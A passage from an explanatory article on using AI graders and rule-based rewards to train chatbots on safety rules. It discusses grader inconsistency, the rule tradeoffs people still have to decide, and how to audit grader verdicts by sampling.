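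A developer could instead always check one rule at a time, as Mu and colleagues did with their propositions. Liao and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Pan et al., in which separate checks gave better results than one combined check. However, with 57 rules and the 64 answers per prompt used in DeepSeekMath's version of GRPO, each prompt would need 3,648 checks. OpenAI's deliberative alignment shortens the list of rules by giving the model only those for the relevant category, but this relies on sorting the request correctly.

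Liao and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their graders, so how much this inconsistency affects a finished model is still unknown.

### The judgements left to people

In their work on rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues assume that the people responsible have already decided which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond to each kind. They treat designing those rules as a separate problem. AI can help draft rules. Several Claude models contributed to Anthropic's constitution, and a model rewrote the rules in Liao and colleagues' experiment. But making a rule clearer can change what it requires, and Liao and colleagues want people to check every revision.

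People also have to decide how the rules trade off against each other, such as whether to accept a few more unsafe answers in exchange for far fewer wrongful refusals. The weights in a rule-based reward implement that choice even if nobody made it deliberately. Hard cases require similar choices. Dina and Fay disagreed about how much risk a crime novel justifies, and an AI grader would apply one answer to every novelist without showing that the question was disputed.

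An AI grader can also have the same blind spots as a rater, as with the US suicide hotline, and it may repeat the mistake in every conversation, whereas different raters might have disagreed. Mu and colleagues warn that moving feedback from people to language models reduces human supervision and may magnify the models' biases.

People therefore still have to check the grader, and they have to do it again whenever a rule, a proposition or the grader itself changes. If they check 400 randomly chosen verdicts and agree with 94% of them, the true agreement rate is probably within about two and a half percentage points of that. But if only 1% of answers break a rule, the sample will contain about four violations, far too few to estimate what share the grader misses. The developer needs to deliberately add borderline and dangerous examples, as OpenAI did with its 518 answers.

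Developers can also find problems in the rules by reviewing conversations on which a grader contradicts itself. Even after training, Gemma was inconsistent on more than a third of conversations, which is too many for people to review during reinforcement learning. But a few dozen would probably be enough to show which rules cause the most trouble, and the developer could then reword those rules or decide which should take priority.
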